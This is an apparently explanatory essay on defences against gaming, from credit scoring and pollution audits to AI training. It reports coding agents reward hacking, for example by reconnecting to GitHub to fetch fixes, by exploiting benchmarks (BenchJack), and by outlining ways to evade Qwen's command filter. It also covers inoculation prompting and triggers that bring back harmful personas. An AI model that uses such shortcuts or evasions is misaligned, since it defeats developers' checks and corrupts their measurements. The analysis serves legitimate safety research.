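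The researchers first measured how hard each habit was to fake by paying people to change one habit at a time. One offer was 3 shillings, about 3 US cents, for each text sent that week. For an extra cent per text, people sent about 25 more texts, but for an extra cent per person called during working hours, they called only 0.5 more people on average. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to fake than incoming ones, and simple measures, such as the average length of calls, were easier to fake than complicated ones, such as how much that length varied. The researchers also ran focus groups to find the best tricks and discussed with every participant ways of changing each habit.

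They then used these costs to choose the weights in the scoring rule. In their model, each person behaves as follows:

habit under the rule = usual habit + weight ÷ cost of faking

If the rule gives 6 points for each unit of some habit, and the difficulty of faking it is 2, people add 3 units and gain 18 points. At 12 points per unit, they add 6 units and gain 72. Doubling the weight quadruples the points gained by faking, so a rule that relies heavily on one easily faked habit is especially vulnerable. The method chooses weights that predict well after people have responded to them.

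Faking does harm mainly because some people are better at it than others. If everyone faked equally, the lender could subtract the same number of points from every score. The researchers estimated that the person at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy as the person at the 10th. A high score may therefore reflect either a high income or a talent for gaming.

In the final stage, the researchers offered people up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as high earners, or as having some other trait, and varied how much they revealed about the rule. Revealing the rule reduced predictive performance by 23 percent on average for standard rules and by about 8 percent for rules built to resist manipulation.

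This is good evidence that a rule can survive publication, at least for a few weeks. But for some traits there was little accuracy to lose, because the twelve phone habits in the researchers' basic model explained only about 2 percent of the variation in people's incomes. The cost estimates will also go out of date if someone finds an easier trick, such as an app that sends texts automatically, and the lender would then have to measure the costs again. The researchers have since retitled the revised paper *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), replacing "proof" with a weaker word.

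### Secrecy and surprise

Many firms prefer to keep their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues accept that some cases may require secrecy but do not consider it robust, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. A random check stays unpredictable even when people know how often it happens. A salesperson can know that the firm reviews one account in ten without knowing which one. The theory of published rules has paid less attention to such checks. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) names audit risk as the lever in its subtitle.

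*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) analyses when an authority should announce where it will check. Suppose a manager can review 10 of a representative's 100 accounts each month, and the representative gains $20 by exaggerating the health of an account. If the penalty is $100 per exaggerated account, random reviews make the expected penalty $10, so the representative profits by exaggerating on every account. The manager would do better to announce the 10 accounts and get honest reports on those. If the penalty is $300, the expected penalty is $30, and the representative has reason to report honestly on all 100 accounts. Announcing the 10 would then remove that reason for the other 90. Unannounced checks therefore deter exaggeration only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of a check exceeds the gain.

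The same arithmetic applies to training a model. Suppose a trick earns a reward of 1 unless it is caught, and a developer audits a tenth of attempts, replacing the reward with a penalty of p whenever the trick was used. The trick then earns 0.9 − 0.1p on average. If an honest attempt succeeds a fifth of the time, the penalty has to be more than 7 before honesty earns more, and on a task that honest attempts almost never solve, it has to be close to 9. The model must also have no way to tell which attempts the developer will audit. If audited tasks look different in any way, training can produce a model that is honest only on those.

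A firm can also leave workers unsure how much each task will count towards their pay. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer, 2018) analyses such plans for a job with two tasks. Suppose a representative has 40 hours to divide between selling and customer care, and at the end of the month the firm will toss a coin to decide which one to pay for, at $10 an hour. Spending all 40 hours on selling earns either $400 or nothing, while splitting them equally earns $200 for certain. Someone who dislikes risk will split the hours equally, even if they know every detail of the plan. But the paper finds that such plans impose more risk for the effort they produce, and the firm may have to pay more to keep people who dislike uncertain pay.

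This defence probably doesn't carry over to AI training. A standard training algorithm raises the average reward regardless of how much the reward varies, so tossing a coin to choose between two measures has the same effect as giving half the reward for each. If one task is slightly easier, the model will learn to put all its effort into that one.

The best field evidence on surprise checks comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, so an auditor who reported the truth risked losing the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59 percent.

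For two years, the researchers assigned auditors at random to about half of the plants in the experiment and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and the auditors didn't know in advance which ones. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

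The reform worked even though the auditors knew that someone might check their work. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeated measurements together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Random assignment probably helped by preventing a factory from promising next year's contract in return for a clean report. Two years may have been too short for factories to find other ways of influencing auditors. The researchers supervised the second set of inspectors during the trial, but a government that copied the scheme would have to keep those inspectors honest itself.

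### Hidden tests and AI judges

For an AI model, the closest equivalent to a surprise inspection is a held-out test. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared such tests with an AI judge. The researchers gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. They held back 30 percent of each problem's tests, with a maximum of ten, and let the agents read and edit the rest. The judge read the problem and the finished program, then classified the program as an honest attempt, a hack, or a "heuristic", meaning a partial method that works only on some inputs.

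OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI together wrote 14 programs that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven were hacks, and three were heuristics. The other four were honest programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case. A developer who punished every failure on a hidden test would therefore sometimes punish honest work.

Hidden tests also missed some cases. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same gaps. Some of its hacks failed even the visible tests, so comparing the two scores did not expose them. On problems with a clear specification, GPT-5 as judge caught every known case and wrongly flagged one program. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added very little to the judge.

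That conclusion rests on only 12 confirmed cases, and people mostly reviewed programs that one of the methods had already flagged. Contest programs are also short, and Zhong and colleagues found that judges did much worse on repairs to large programs than on contest problems.

No agent in the experiment knew about the hidden tests, and none had trained against the judge. A model that trains against a judge can learn what the judge accepts, such as comments that make a shortcut sound reasonable, but comments don't affect the result of a hidden test. Hidden tests also take few resources, so they are worth keeping even where a judge catches more today.

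But a hidden test becomes less reliable once a developer acts on its results. Suppose a developer makes 100 versions of a model, each of which passes 60 percent of such tests on average, and keeps the version that does best on 100 hidden tests. If the versions differ only by luck, the winner will score about 72 percent. That score overstates the model's ability even though no tests leaked, so the developer needs a new set of hidden tests to measure it.

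### Closing one loophole at a time

The Qwen team at Alibaba trained a coding agent on real repairs to public programs. Git, the system that records changes to these programs, keeps a history that includes the correct repairs. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team removed the links and labels that led to later versions. As training continued, the agent learned to reconnect the program to GitHub, the website that hosts it, or to download it again.

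The team could not cut off the agents' internet access, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that combined a link to a GitHub project with a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the agent what it had done wrong. The team then read records of the agents' work and reported that it had effectively eliminated the hacking.

A filter like this is probably easy to avoid. An agent could save the web address in a file with one command and use it with the next, so that neither command contains both parts. Measures of hacking that count words have the same weakness. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports the same trick in training, a similar repair, and a count of phrases such as "git log --all" to track attempts. Git has many other commands that reveal later changes. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists methods that include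 fetching the fix from the live website, reading branches that remain when someone copies a project, and searching Git's internal storage for leftover pieces.

Four months after its report on the filter, the Qwen team published *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which describes a broader defence. A monitor reviewed everything an agent did during an attempt, including the commands it ran, the files it opened and the websites it visited, and penalised known shortcuts. After each stage of training, an AI reviewer looked through recent attempts for new tricks, and the team added the recurring ones to the monitor's list. The table shows the average results on three benchmarks.

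| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The same monitor that penalised the agents in training also counted their shortcuts at the end. If the agents had learned a trick that was not on the list, passes that used it would be counted as honest work in the first row. The fall in total passes is some reassurance, because agents that had swapped their old shortcuts for equally good hidden ones would have had no reason to pass fewer tasks. But a separate check on the passes in the first row would be much better evidence. The comparison is also between a monitor and no monitor, so it doesn't show how much the regular updates contributed.

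In another of the team's experiments, some AI judges scored web pages from their code and screenshots, and models trained on those scores learned to write longer and longer code. Another judge scored what happened when a program clicked buttons and filled in forms on the finished page. That score is difficult to raise without making the page work better, and training on it produced better pages and kept the length of the code stable.

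*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable, and that developers must keep improving their checks along with the models. This is plausible for most programming, where nobody can write down everything a good program should do. But it is too strong as a general law. If a sound proof checker accepts a proof of a precisely stated theorem, the proof is correct however capable the model that wrote it.

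### Looking for loopholes first

Developers can look for loopholes before a model in training finds them. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang and colleagues present BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent studies a benchmark, lists its weaknesses and writes a program to exploit them. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws. On nine of the ten, the exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. For SWE-bench Verified, nine lines of code, placed in a file that the testing software loads automatically, changed every test result to a pass.

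A second agent then repaired the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found new exploits when it attacked the repaired versions. Only four of the repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. The other benchmarks had deeper problems, such as running the agent and the grader in the same place, which lets the agent tamper with whatever the grader uses. Fixing that requires redesigning the benchmark.

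Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and repair on the four better-designed benchmarks. After three rounds, fewer than 10 percent of the tasks in each benchmark were hackable, and BenchJack could no longer hack any tasks in two of them.

This study comes closer than most to testing a defence against an adaptive adversary, because BenchJack could examine each repair before attacking again. However, the attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may have overlooked the same flaws. A more capable attacker might also find flaws where this one found none. The obvious next step is to repeat the attack whenever a stronger model appears.

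A firm could do the same with a pay plan. Before introducing it, the sales director could offer a prize to the representative who finds the most profitable way to abuse it. Representatives might keep their best ideas for later, a problem BenchJack's developers didn't have to consider.

### Telling a model not to cheat, or that it may

The cheapest defence is to ask. In 2025 METR tried adding different requests to a task on which a model often cheated. Rogero reprints the results:

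| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the intended approach | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| A claim that the work will help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every figure is a multiple of 5 percent, which would fit 20 attempts per row. If so, the differences between the rows could easily be chance, and they aren't good evidence that asking for the intended method makes cheating worse. Still, none of the requests came close to stopping the model.

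Other instructions have worked much better, such as the strictest wording in Zhong and colleagues' experiments and Hoang's definition of "ability". Those instructions specified what the model should do or what a word meant, while "do not cheat" leaves open what counts as cheating.

Even a precise instruction can fail in training if the model is rewarded for violating it. Golechha and colleagues trained four models, and all four learned to use loopholes they had been instructed to avoid. A model trained this way may also learn to disregard instructions in general.

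*Inoculation prompting* removes the contradiction between exploiting loopholes and following instructions by telling the model during training that it may exploit them. The developer leaves this permission out when the model goes into use. Rogero notes that the method also lets developers see where their rewards are hackable, though researchers don't understand well why it works. When MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used it in 2025, models that had learned to hack were much less likely to misbehave in unrelated ways. The models still hacked during training, so the method limits the damage from gaming but doesn't prevent gaming.

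In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the method by training GPT-4.1 on examples of insecure code, which normally makes a model misbehave in other areas too. Each example included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which was meant to explain the bad code away. The trained models behaved much better in ordinary tests, but they gave harmful answers under some innocent instructions, such as one to be a direct and honest assistant. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor versions trained on secure code did this.

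In another experiment, 90 of the training examples gave answers that matched the life of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the models later called themselves Hitler in 31 percent of answers to a question written in the format of those examples. When the researchers added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training, most models almost never did so. But repeating the instruction after training raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the behaviour back in some models. The models had apparently tied the behaviour to wording similar to the instruction's, regardless of what that wording meant.

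Most of these experiments trained a model on text it had not written, whereas training by reward uses the model's own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues therefore also trained GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers, either its own or another model's. When they repeated the training instruction afterwards, the model gave harmful answers 11.6 percent of the time if it had been trained on its own answers and 21.6 percent if it had been trained on the other model's. Training on its own answers also stopped innocent instructions from triggering harmful answers. This suggests that the gaps are smaller in the kind of training Anthropic used, but training on its own answers did not help a second model, Qwen3-32B.

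The study also shows that ordinary tests can miss such problems. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary, helpful conversation. In standard tests, the model gave harmful answers less than 0.4 percent of the time. When the researchers told it to write its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 percent. Besides hiding a test from a model, a developer has to make the test resemble the conditions in which the model learned to misbehave, and may not know what those conditions were.

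Models often don't admit to cheating when asked, so developers also monitor their written reasoning. This can reveal cheating, but it becomes less reliable if training rewards a model for passing the monitor's checks.

### What it takes to beat each defence

The defences differ most in what an adversary has to find out to beat them. Learning a secret rule defeats it for good, but an adversary who knows that checks are random still has to guess where the next one will fall.

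| Defence | What the other side must learn to beat it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secret rule | The rule, through a leak or from past decisions | Mainly argument; Hardt and colleagues consider it fragile |
| Published rule that favours features costly to fake | A cheaper way to fake them | In Kenya, publication cost 8% of performance, against 23% for standard rules (Björkegren and colleagues) |
| Random checks | Which cases the checker will pick, how to influence the checker, or that penalties are too small to matter | In Gujarat, false reports of compliance fell by 80% over two years, as part of a wider reform |
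| Uncertain pay weights | Nothing, if they are indifferent to risk; otherwise, how the firm will choose | Theory only |
| Held-out tests | Which inputs the hidden tests leave out | Three partial solutions passed every hidden test (Gabor and colleagues) |
| AI judge | What the judge accepts | No known misses on clear contest problems, but no model had trained against the judge (Gabor and colleagues) |
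| Blocking a known loophole | Another route to the same answer | Qwen's agents found new routes after the first repair; most single repairs to benchmarks left many tasks hackable (Wang and colleagues) |
| Repeated search and repair | A flaw that the searcher can't find | Hackable tasks fell below 10% on four well-designed benchmarks (Wang and colleagues) |
| Regularly updated monitor | A trick that is not yet on the list | Passes with flagged shortcuts fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, by the monitor's own count (*The Verification Horizon*) |
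| Instruction not to cheat | That cheating still earns the reward | Cheating stayed at 70 to 95% in METR's test, though precise instructions have worked elsewhere |
| Inoculation prompting | Nothing new; wording like that used in training can bring the misbehaviour back | Less spread of misbehaviour at Anthropic, but harmful answers returned in up to 11.6% of cases even when GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers (Dubiński and colleagues) |
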